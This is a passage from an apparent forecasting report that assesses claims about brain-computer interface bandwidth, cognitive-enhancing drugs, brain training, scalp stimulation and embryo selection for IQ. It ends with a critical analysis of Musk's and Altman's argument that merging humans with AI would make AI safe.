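| Optical recording, 2021 | About 2 years | 20 years | 2046 |

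Much of the spread among the electrode estimates comes from statistical choices. The usual straight-line fit weights every study equally, while xcorr's method gives more weight to the largest counts, which are mostly recent. xcorr also forecast that electrodes would record a million neurons by 2045. That forecast is still unresolved, and it assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking and that growth meets no limit. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about 7 years.

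DARPA's 2016 goal called for much faster growth than any of these rates. Going from about 100 channels to a million neurons in four years would have required doubling every 3.6 months.

In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) extended the trend and estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain was between two decades and a century away. That range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use for planning. The trend is an even weaker guide to recording in people, because a probe for a mouse experiment doesn't have to last for decades or get through a clinical trial.

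More electrodes also bring diminishing returns. Hahn and colleagues measured how accurately each array's signals pointed from the cursor to the target, as a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio rose with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. If this held for larger arrays, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would help only as much as going from one to a thousand. Nobody knows whether it does, since these arrays had only 96 electrodes. The best three arrays reached ratios above 4.5, compared with 6.29 for healthy people using a mouse, so the signal for cursor control doesn't have to improve much more to match a hand on a mouse.

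### Musk's forecast of a thousand bits per second

On 2 August 2024, Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Neuralink would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude" over the coming years, and mentioned 100 bits per second and then a thousand. He also said that the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had reached twice the world record. Popular Science could not tell which record he meant, but he was probably comparing Arbaugh's 8.0 bits per second with the 3.7 to 4.2 that a man in the BrainGate trial reached in 2017.

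Musk dated those two figures only to "the years to come", so the forecast has no deadline and no delay ratio. The best score has since risen from 8.0 in May 2024 to just over 10 in January 2026, an increase of about a quarter in 20 months. At that rate of growth, an implant user would reach 100 around 2043, though two personal bests from different people are too little data to establish a trend. The 200 bits per second that Paradromics measured in sheep doesn't count toward the forecast, because the sheep were only hearing tones.

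In January 2024, Musk had posted the more modest goal of letting someone like Stephen Hawking communicate faster than a speed typist or an auctioneer. An advanced typist types about 120 words per minute, roughly twice Casey Harrell's 56.

### Neurons killed for each neuron recorded

Every electrode that enters the brain pushes tissue aside. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, calls the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded the "butcher number". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about ways to increase human intelligence, argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that today's electrodes can't be used for millions of connections because they kill more neurons than they record. He says current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections and thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. In *Prosthetic connectivity*,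 written as tsvibt (2022), he gave the loss of 0.1% of cortical neurons as an example of damage that might be too much.

The strength of this argument depends on the electrode. Rough estimates put the butcher number at about 200 for the type of array used in the BrainGate trials and about 2.5 for Neuropixels. The human cortex has around 16 billion neurons. Recording a million of them would kill about 200 million with the BrainGate type, or 1.25% of the cortex, far above Benson-Tilsen's example. With Neuropixels it would kill 2.5 million, or 0.016%. However, the losses would be mostly in the areas the implant was meant to serve, and these figures leave out bleeding and inflammation.

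Neuropixels does less damage because many recording sites share one shaft, only 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section. Urai and colleagues also point to flexible electrodes that surgeons could inject as a mesh or insert with a stiff guide. But a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 92,000 neurons, and each electrode can in theory record from about 100 at most, according to *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*. Even at that limit, covering one cubic millimetre would take about 920 electrodes, almost as many as Neuralink's whole implant has.

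The start-up Merge Labs is pursuing ultrasound, which does not require putting anything sharp into the tissue. Ultrasound travels well through soft tissue, but *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* puts its resolution at about 100 micrometres. At the density of mouse cortex, a cube that wide contains about 90 neurons, so the signal blends them together. Researchers hope to improve the resolution with better image processing and by genetically altering cells.

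Implants might connect to the brain through living neurons instead of wires. On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent on laying lab-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex, where they grow connections down into the brain. A camera reads the grafted cells' glow, and a light source activates them. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes tests in which eleven mice learned to control the pitch of a tone with their grafted neurons, beating chance as a group by the third day. Sending information into the brain was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to use it, after 21 days on average.

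Science Corporation, which two of the patent's inventors founded, has a similar device. Its researchers placed about 90,000 mouse neurons on the brain in tiny wells, and about half the wells still held neurons three weeks later. Co-founder Max Hodak told Bloomberg in November that he hoped for a first human trial within 16 months. That makes the company's target March 2028, and it is still unresolved. The grafts avoid most of the cutting, but they would need to survive for decades, and about half the wells had lost their neurons within three weeks.

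### Ten bits per second

Suppose engineers solve all of this. A person might still have nothing faster to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour carries only about ten bits per second, however people produce it. Their measure is:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's next action. It is the negative of the sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole context, including the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero for a typist copying a manuscript without mistakes, because the manuscript determines the next key.

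Which differences count depends on the task. In typing, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key a millisecond later does not. An advanced typist produces two words a second, at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one takes about ten bits.

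Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit, since people also memorise information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder memorised the starting position, one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion memorised a shuffled deck of cards, which has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, in 12.74 seconds, or about 17.7 bits per second.

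| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

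"Ten" therefore stands for a range of about 5 to 50. Some of the higher figures don't fully allow for predictability. The choice of estimate also matters, since the typist's rate would double to about 20 at the 9.77 bits per word that Jayalath and colleagues use. The higher figures don't help Musk's case much, because even 50 is only a twentieth of a thousand.

Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that thought is far richer than speech. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Neither their forecast nor Musk's has a deadline, but the best cursor score so far fits theirs better.

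### Capacity, decodable states and expression

Jiang separates three things that people call bandwidth to explain why a better implant might not produce a faster speaker. The first is interface capacity, which is how many signals the device can record. The second is decodable neural states, which are what software can work out from those signals. The third is what the user selects, recognises and confirms as their own expression. A decoder might detect a word that someone is reading silently, or a movement that they prepare and then cancel. Sending either would increase the output, but the person wouldn't have communicated anything.

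In this account, more electrodes can still help by reducing errors and by letting software predict the user's choice, so that fewer selections are necessary. Eventually, though, the limit is how fast the person can form and confirm choices. Jiang gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, but brain rhythms have stayed very similar, perhaps because the brain has to match the timing of muscles, which work at much the same speed in every species. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't quantify the limit.

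### What the measure leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, estimates such a rate in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He considers 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second. Describing posture this way takes about 465 bits per second. But a person doesn't choose each of those positions separately, so the figure supports high-capacity implants more for moving a robotic body than for faster communication.

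Angle's other, stronger point is that a decoder may need thousands of electrodes to recover ten bits per second reliably, just as a speed camera needs a detailed image to read the few characters on a licence plate. Angle has a commercial interest in this argument, because Angle's company is developing high-capacity implants, but the point holds regardless, and Jiang makes it too.

It is harder to settle whether inner thought runs faster than behaviour, because every measurement in the table requires someone to do something. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a forum post, argues that speech and text are extremely inefficient and that people could share understanding much faster by exchanging neural states, but it assumes hardware that doesn't exist. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, though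 neither he nor Meister can explain it. Meister considers it a deep mystery why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel. Jiang leaves open how fast inner thought runs.

Input might have a different limit. The cones of one eye can take in about 1.6 gigabits per second, but people act on only a tiny part of that. Benson-Tilsen suggests stimulation could bypass the narrow area of sharp vision and present a whole paragraph at once, or deliver data with too many dimensions for a screen. He concedes the reader might still have to read the paragraph piece by piece. One old report describes a person who seemed to memorise images of 10,000 random dots in two minutes each, an input rate of about 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt it because no supporting reports followed.

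### A test with a deck of cards

An experiment with a memory athlete who has an implant could decide much of this. The volunteer would memorise a shuffled deck of cards, then run through it silently as fast as possible while software decoded each card. Recovering the whole order in 20 seconds would mean 11 bits per second, and recovering it in two seconds would mean 113. Neither reading speed nor muscle movement would limit the volunteer's speed. The volunteer would check the decoded order afterwards. In a second version, they would have to approve each card as it appeared, and the difference in speed would show how much confirmation slows the output.

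Researchers would repeat the test with progressively more electrodes switched on. A rate well above 50 bits per second would refute Zheng and Meister. A low rate might only reflect a poor decoder, so it would support them only if extra electrodes kept making each card easier to identify while the volunteer got no faster. The best decoders still rely on attempted speech and movement, so the silent version will have to wait for better ones. For input, researchers could deliver random symbols by stimulation and compare how quickly the volunteer learned them that way and by reading.

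## Forecasts about smart drugs, brain training and embryo selection

Companies already market drugs, training programs and scalp stimulators as ways to sharpen healthy minds without implants, and genetic tests for embryos as a way to have a cleverer child. Forecasters and sellers were often right that such products would be available, but much less accurate about how well they would work and how many people would use them.

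| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug companies may turn away from mental health after five to ten more years without a major success | 2005 | 2015 | Largely correct |
| Drugs that improve thinking and attention might be available for non-medical use | 2005 | 2015 | Overdue, delay ratio at least 2.2 |
| The same drugs, by companies that gave a longer range | 2005 | 2025 | Overdue, at least 1.1 |
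| Students' use of stimulants to get better grades is likely to grow | 2008 | None | No score |
| Embryo selection may have significant but probably not drastic effects | 2014 | 2064 | Open |
| Researchers can grow human eggs and sperm in the laboratory | 2025 | 2032 | Open |

### What forecasters expected of smart drugs

In 2004 and 2005, the UK government's Foresight programme studied how people might be using drugs that act on the brain by 2025. Foresight's *Drugs futures 2025?* (2005) states that it "does not offer predictions", so its statements are closer to scenarios than to forecasts. Foresight still thought it likely that scientists would produce a wide range of "cognition enhancers", and that healthy people might come to use them "as coffee is today". The University of Bristol's *Brain science, addiction and drugs*, which announced the findings, left out the disclaimer and said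 that cognition enhancers could be less than 20 years away.

The dates in the table come from a survey of nine drug companies, which had to reply by February 2005. Foresight asked them which drugs the industry could develop specifically for non-medical use. Several respondents thought that enhancers of thinking and attention might be available in ten years. Others named such drugs, including "a better caffeine", among the most likely products in 10 to 20 years. Both forecast dates have passed, and no regulator has approved a drug for making healthy people think better.

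Most respondents had expected this. They said that companies would not be able to develop drugs only for healthy people in the foreseeable future, because the safety standards would be impossibly high. British rules also allowed companies to use animals only to develop treatments for illness. The respondents expected companies to get drugs approved for medical conditions instead, knowing that healthy people would take them too. This had already happened with modafinil. Doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, but other people take it to stay alert. The respondents expected more such drugs, and in 2019 the FDA approved one, solriamfetol, for sleepiness caused by narcolepsy or sleep apnoea.

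Foresight also warned that five to ten more years without a blockbuster could push drug companies out of mental health. GSK and AstraZeneca both cut back their psychiatric research in 2010, and Pfizer stopped looking for new neuroscience drugs in 2018. This was the project's best forecast, and these cutbacks help explain why the others failed. The smart drugs available to healthy people today are still mostly the ones Foresight described in 2005.

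In a 2008 commentary in *Nature*, *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, Henry Greely and colleagues argued that competent adults should be free to take such drugs. They cited a survey which estimated that almost 7% of American university students had used prescription stimulants to improve their grades, and that on some campuses up to 25% had done so in the past year. They called these students "early adopters of a trend that is likely to grow".

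### How many people take them

Fewer young Americans now take stimulant medication without a medical reason than a decade ago. *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report* (Patrick, Miech and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.2% of people aged 19 to 30 had done so in 2015, 6.3% in 2020 and 3.9% in 2025. Use was lowest, at 1.6%, among those aged 19 and 20, many of whom are students. It grew only among adults aged 35 to 50, from 1.9% to 3.0%.

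SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) puts the total at 3.9 million Americans aged 12 or older in 2025, or about 1.3%. That share has been stable since 2021. Foresight's comparison with coffee was far off, but Greely and colleagues gave no date, so their forecast may have been right for several years before use fell.

These surveys count everyone who misuses stimulants, including people who take them to get high or stay awake at parties. They miss people who exaggerate symptoms to get a prescription, as Greely and colleagues said some patients were already doing. The number of people who take stimulants to think better could therefore be higher or lower than the surveys suggest.

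*Non‐Medical Use of Prescription Stimulants in Australia* reports that most people who took stimulants non-medically had also used an illegal drug. Some of those who had not may have been seeking better concentration. *Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university* reports that 33 of 287 students (11.5%) said they had ever used "cognitive-enhancing supplements", a looser category than prescription drugs.

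### How well the drugs work

Greely and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how large the drugs' effects were, or whether they carried over from simple laboratory tests to real work. Researchers have since measured the size of the effects fairly well. They usually report a standardised mean difference, the gap between average scores on the drug and on placebo divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A difference of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

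*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. The overall effect size was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin. Methylphenidate's effect was larger on some tests, at 0.43 for recall and 0.42 for sustained attention. Dextroamphetamine, an ingredient of Adderall, had no significant effect.

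A separate analysis of 19 trials, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), found an effect of 0.10 for a single dose of modafinil. Taking 200 milligrams was no better than taking 100. Some earlier estimates were much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, nearly seven times the overall figure Roberts and colleagues later found, but still concluded that drugs were no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep.

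Modafinil has been reviewed more favourably. Scientific American's *A Safe Drug to Boost Brainpower* called it the only drug to have passed rigorous tests of cognitive enhancement. Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katharine Brem reviewed 24 studies in 2015 and found that it helped more consistently on long, complex tests than on simple ones. If so, averages over many simple tests would understate its value. But *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a small trial in men, found that modafinil did not significantly improve any result. In the same trial, methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning, and caffeine improved sustained attention.

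### Stimulants on hard problems

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested whether stimulants help with problems that take real thought. They asked 40 people aged 18 to 35 to choose, from items with different weights and values, the most valuable combination that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. Taking the items with the best ratio of value to weight often gives a good answer but not the best one, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of items. Many everyday tasks, such as planning a delivery route, are hard in the same way.

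Each participant came for four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, and the order varied between people. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which one they had taken. In each session they tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

Participants worked harder when they took the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in or out of the knapsack. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value they packed fell slightly on the drugs (P = 0.02).

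The quality of effort, measured as the value gained per move, fell with all three drugs. Bowman and colleagues traced this to less systematic choices. On the drugs, people's first full knapsack shared fewer items with the best one. People who were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on each drug, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil.

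Forty people taking single doses of each drug are too few to settle the question, and the reversal in particular needs independent replication. Still, the experiment may explain why people believe in these drugs, since someone who works longer and feels more motivated could easily conclude that they are thinking better.

*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* supports the same conclusion. It analysed data from 5,795 children, 337 of whom were taking stimulants. Children taking stimulants reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a memory task but did not give significantly more correct answers. Children who slept longer had better scores and school grades. These are correlations, so other differences between the children could explain them.

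### Brain training and the Lumosity settlement

Companies that sold brain training made claims about the present rather than dated forecasts. The best-known was Lumos Labs, whose Lumosity program offered about 40 games. Its advertisements suggested that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, would help people at work and school and protect them from memory loss and dementia. In January 2016, the company agreed to pay $2 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it lacked adequate evidence for these claims. The full judgment was $50 million, but the commission suspended most of it because the company could not pay it.

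The case for brain training depends on transfer, meaning improvement on abilities that the games do not train. People almost always get better at the games. In 2008, a study by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues gave many researchers hope that transfer was possible too. Volunteers watched a moving square while listening to a series of letters, and had to notice when the square's position or the letter matched the one from several steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, they scored higher on tests of reasoning that they had not practised.

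Larger studies did not support this. In a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 people trained online for six weeks. They improved on every task they practised, but not on other tests, even closely related ones. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 87 publications on working-memory training. They found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning when the comparison group had also been given an activity. The comparison group needs one because people who know they are training may expect to do better and try harder on the final test.

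Lumosity's own trial was more favourable. In 2015, the company compared people who played its games for ten weeks with people who did online crosswords, about 4,700 in total. It reported that both groups improved, but that the Lumosity group improved by about 0.26 standard deviations more. The trial measured improvement with short computer tests, which are more similar to the games than to a job. In 2017, Joseph Kable and colleagues compared ten weeks of Lumosity with ordinary video games in 128 young adults and found no additional benefit.

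### Twenty years of the ACTIVE trial

The strongest evidence for brain training comes from ACTIVE, a US trial that enrolled about 2,800 people aged 65 or older in the late 1990s. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. Each course had ten sessions of about an hour. In speed training, people identified an object in the centre of a screen while locating another near the edge. As they improved, the computer showed the objects for less time. Some participants also had booster sessions about one and three years later.

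| Training | Effect on the trained ability straight after training | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.26 | No significant effect |
| Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Speed | 1.46 | 0.66 |

A measurable effect ten years after about ten hours of training is impressive, but it was limited to the ability people had practised. After ten years, all three trained groups reported less difficulty than the untrained group with everyday tasks such as managing money, but they did no better when researchers watched them do such tasks.

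In early 2026, the ACTIVE researchers used insurance records to report on dementia diagnoses over 20 years. Of the people who had speed training with boosters, 40% had been diagnosed, compared with 49% of the untrained group. Their risk was 25% lower after accounting for the time to diagnosis. Neither speed training without boosters nor the other kinds of training had a significant effect.

The result lends some support to a claim that Lumosity made without evidence, though the trial tested a different program. It is not conclusive, partly because only people who had attended most of the first ten sessions could get boosters, so they may have been healthier or more motivated from the start than the untrained group. The trial also compared several kinds of training, which makes it more likely that one would look effective by chance. Even if the training does prevent dementia in old people,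 that is not cognitive enhancement.

### Electrical stimulation through the scalp

Stimulators that pass a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp have been on sale to the public for more than a decade. Early studies suggested they could improve memory, arithmetic and learning. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues combined the studies of single sessions in healthy people, using only outcomes that at least two research groups had measured. They found no reliable effect on any kind of thinking. Critics objected that the experiments were too different to pool.

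There is also a physical reason for doubt. In experiments on human cadavers, the scalp and skull diverted about three-quarters of the current before it reached the brain. The remaining current is too weak to make neurons fire, although it might change how readily they fire.

Alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's rhythms, has produced more promising results. In 2022, Shrey Grover and colleagues reported that 20 minutes of stimulation a day for four days improved older people's memory for word lists, and that the benefit lasted at least a month. One laboratory tested all 150 participants, and other laboratories have been unable to repeat many of this field's early successes.

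### The gain from choosing among embryos

Embryo selection can affect only future children. A couple having IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often has several embryos to choose from. A company reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The couple can then ask the clinic to transfer the embryo with the highest score.

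The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how much their scores differ:

gain = i × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the population. The formula halves R² because siblings share much of their DNA, so the variance of scores among one couple's embryos is only about half that among unrelated people. The factor i is how many standard deviations above the average the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

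If a genetic score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos is 15 × √0.025, or 2.37 points. With ten embryos, the highest-scoring one is expected to be 1.54 × 2.37, or about 3.7, points above the average. If the score explained 10%, the gain would be 5.2 points. Doubling the explained variation raises the gain by only 41% because the gain is proportional to the square root of the explained variation.

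| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | 5%, but a third weaker within families | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 11.5 |

The column for weaker prediction is included because a score can partly reflect upbringing. Parents with variants linked to education tend to have more schooling and to raise their children differently. This improves predictions of differences between families, but it doesn't help in choosing between sibling embryos, which would grow up in the same home. The loss of a third is illustrative, since the true loss depends on the score.

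The assumption of ten usable embryos is also optimistic. Many couples have far fewer, especially if the woman is in her late thirties or older, and not every transferred embryo becomes a baby. If a couple starts with ten and transfers them in order of rank until one becomes a baby, with an even chance of success each time, the expected gain falls from 3.7 points to about 2.7.

These are averages, and one child's IQ can differ from them by far more than the gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the top-scoring embryo of ten has only about a 60% chance of growing up to have a higher IQ than one picked at random from the other nine.

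### Shulman and Bostrom's estimates

The last column of the table matches the assumption behind the best-known figures in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, as it would with a score that explained half of all variation in IQ. Choosing one embryo from ten would then raise IQ by up to 11.5 points, and choosing one from a hundred by up to 18.8.

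They presented these as the most that selection could achieve, not as a forecast for a given year. A score that explains 5% gives about a third of the maximum. They forecast that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. That forecast looks reasonable so far. About 2.6% of American babies born in 2023 were conceived by IVF. If each of those babies had gained 3.7 IQ points, the average IQ of all babies born that year would have risen by about 0.1 points.

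Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects if scientists could turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. Couples could then have hundreds of embryos, but the gain from selection grows much more slowly than the number of embryos. With a score that explains 5%, going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain from 3.7 points to 5.9. Scientists could achieve more by growing eggs and sperm from the selected embryos, combining them and selecting again, so that the gains add up over several generations in the laboratory.

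Scientists have produced healthy mice from lab-grown eggs, but no one has done this in humans. In 2025, a team in Oregon made 82 human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells. After fertilisation, about 9% developed for roughly six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. Katsuhiko Hayashi, a leading researcher in the field, said that year that lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. Even if Hayashi is right, researchers will still have to show that the children would be healthy before couples can safely use these eggs and sperm.

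### What companies sell

The forecast that parents would be able to select embryos for intelligence came true within about a decade. In October 2024, The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and telling customers that selection could yield a gain of more than six IQ points. In June 2025, Nucleus Genomics launched a service that included IQ prediction and cost $5,999 for up to 20 embryos. Herasight, which began selling publicly that summer, charged up to $50,000.

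Independent estimates are lower. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos would add about 2.5 points. Shai Carmi, a co-author of that study, told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the gain was about three or four points. By the formula above, gaining six points from ten embryos requires a score that explains about 13.5% of the variation and predicts equally well within families. Companies may have scores that good, since they can combine more data than the earlier studies used. They can check the scores by comparing adult siblings, but the children born from selected embryos are still too young to test.

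A gain of 3.7 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the average effect of methylphenidate on a healthy adult's test scores. The drug wears off within hours, whereas a genetic difference would last for life. But a child conceived this month will not turn 20 until 2047 and is unlikely to finish a doctorate before the 2050s. That delay matters for anyone who hopes enhanced people will help make AI safe.

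### Gene editing in adults

Editing the genes of adults would avoid that wait. In 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. Doctors take out the patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by editing cells in his liver with an editor designed for his mutation.

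Each treatment targets a single gene in a kind of cell that doctors can reach. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which have tiny effects, and scientists often do not know which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect. A gene editor would have to reach billions of neurons and make hundreds of changes in each without causing harmful changes elsewhere in the genome. Some of the variants probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult might do nothing.

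In a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman argued that such editing might significantly raise adult intelligence. They set out a research plan but gave no dated forecast. Researchers would first have to show in animals that they can safely make many edits across the brain. They would then need healthy volunteers willing to accept changes to their neurons that nobody knows how to reverse.

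## The argument for merging with AI as a safety measure

Elon Musk chose brain interfaces over genetics because he thought genetics was too slow. He told Tim Urban of Wait But Why in 2017 that a person takes twenty years to become an adult, and "we just don't have that amount of time". He wanted to merge living adults with AI so that they would have no separate AI to fear.

### From neural laces to "The Merge"

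Musk was making a version of this argument by June 2016, when he told technology leaders that people would need "neural laces" in their brains to keep up with AI, according to Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He explained it that September to Sam Altman, his OpenAI co-founder, in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). Musk said he was less worried that AI would immediately turn on people by itself than that a dictator or an intelligence agency would get control of it.

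Musk wanted to make AI widely available and give people a much faster connection to it. He compared the result to the way the brain already combines a cortex, which does the thinking, with an older limbic system, which supplies the instincts. He said he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. In his view, if anyone who wanted an AI layer could have one, nobody would need to fear an AI dictator, because "we are the AI, collectively". He said this would solve "the control problem", though he described it only as the best outcome he could think of.

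Urban tried to describe how having such a layer would feel. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and someone whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it themselves. Musk told Urban that this depended on bandwidth. He said that if communication with people is too slow, an AI will act independently of them, and the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn against them. Urban wrote that he fully understood the idea one night but had lost it by the next day.

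Altman gave a different reason in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so he wanted people and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075, and he expected it sooner than most people did.

Nobody can score that range, because there is no clear test for whether Altman's merger has happened. Electrodes in the brain would count, but so would everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought phones and social media had already started the process. He later wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. The Nation (2026) contrasted the essay with a tweet from May 2026, in which Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities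 to replace them".

### Merge Labs and its ultrasound interface

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to pursue the idea. The company raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's source put the figure at $250 million. The investors included OpenAI, Bain Capital and the technology entrepreneur Gabe Newell. Altman runs OpenAI, but *Investing in Merge Labs* (OpenAI, 2026) says he co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity".

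Merge Labs tells job applicants that it wants to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". The molecules are proteins that would sit inside neurons and change with the cells' activity in a way that ultrasound can detect. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder and Caltech professor, has developed such proteins in his laboratory. Two other co-founders, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, previously built ultrasound interfaces at a non-profit organisation. The company's first device might sit on top of the dura, and a later one might sit outside the head, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

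The proteins matter because ordinary ultrasound detects changes in blood volume, not the firing of neurons, so it has the same kind of delay as Facebook's headset. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the lag at one to two seconds, although the scanner can produce an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds. Merge's proteins would have to signal neural activity much faster to support quick communication.

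Merge would probably need gene therapy to get the proteins into neurons, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. A sufficient dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Shapiro points out that doctors use ultrasound to image babies, but those scans are short, and Zhang lists the safety of long-term exposure as an open question. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take "many years". The company plans to start with medical trials and has given no date that could be checked.

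Merge's backers don't present it mainly as protection against AI. OpenAI's announcement is about giving people a more natural way to use AI, and Blania told Core Memory he wanted people to become more imaginative and understand things better. The safety argument still comes mostly from Musk's interviews and Altman's essay.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, Musk's and Urban's statements amount to this:

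1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves, whether or not that is wise.
2. If this AI remains separate from people, it may pursue goals that harm them, or a small group may use it to dominate everyone else.
3. A fast enough brain interface would make an AI part of its user, as the cortex and the limbic system are parts of one person.
4. An AI that is part of a person would act on that person's wishes.
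5. If billions of people had such an AI, no one person, company or machine could overpower the rest.
6. These interfaces can reach billions of people before separate AI gets too far ahead.

If all six are true, brain interfaces are a good way to make AI safer. Musk claims a little less. When Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than its user, Musk conceded that an interface would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

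People who want to slow AI down reject the first premise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that writers about transcending human limits, including Altman, tend to treat the outcome as inevitable. The fifth premise holds only if defence is about as easy as attack. Musk argues that one Superman is dangerous but a planet of them is not, which is true only if the others can stop one who turns violent before he does much harm.

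The fourth premise is the one that would make the AI safe, and it rests mainly on a comparison with the brain. The cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it still spends much of its effort satisfying hunger and fear. But the two evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without that body. A company trains an AI separately, and connecting it to a brain would not by itself change what the training produced.

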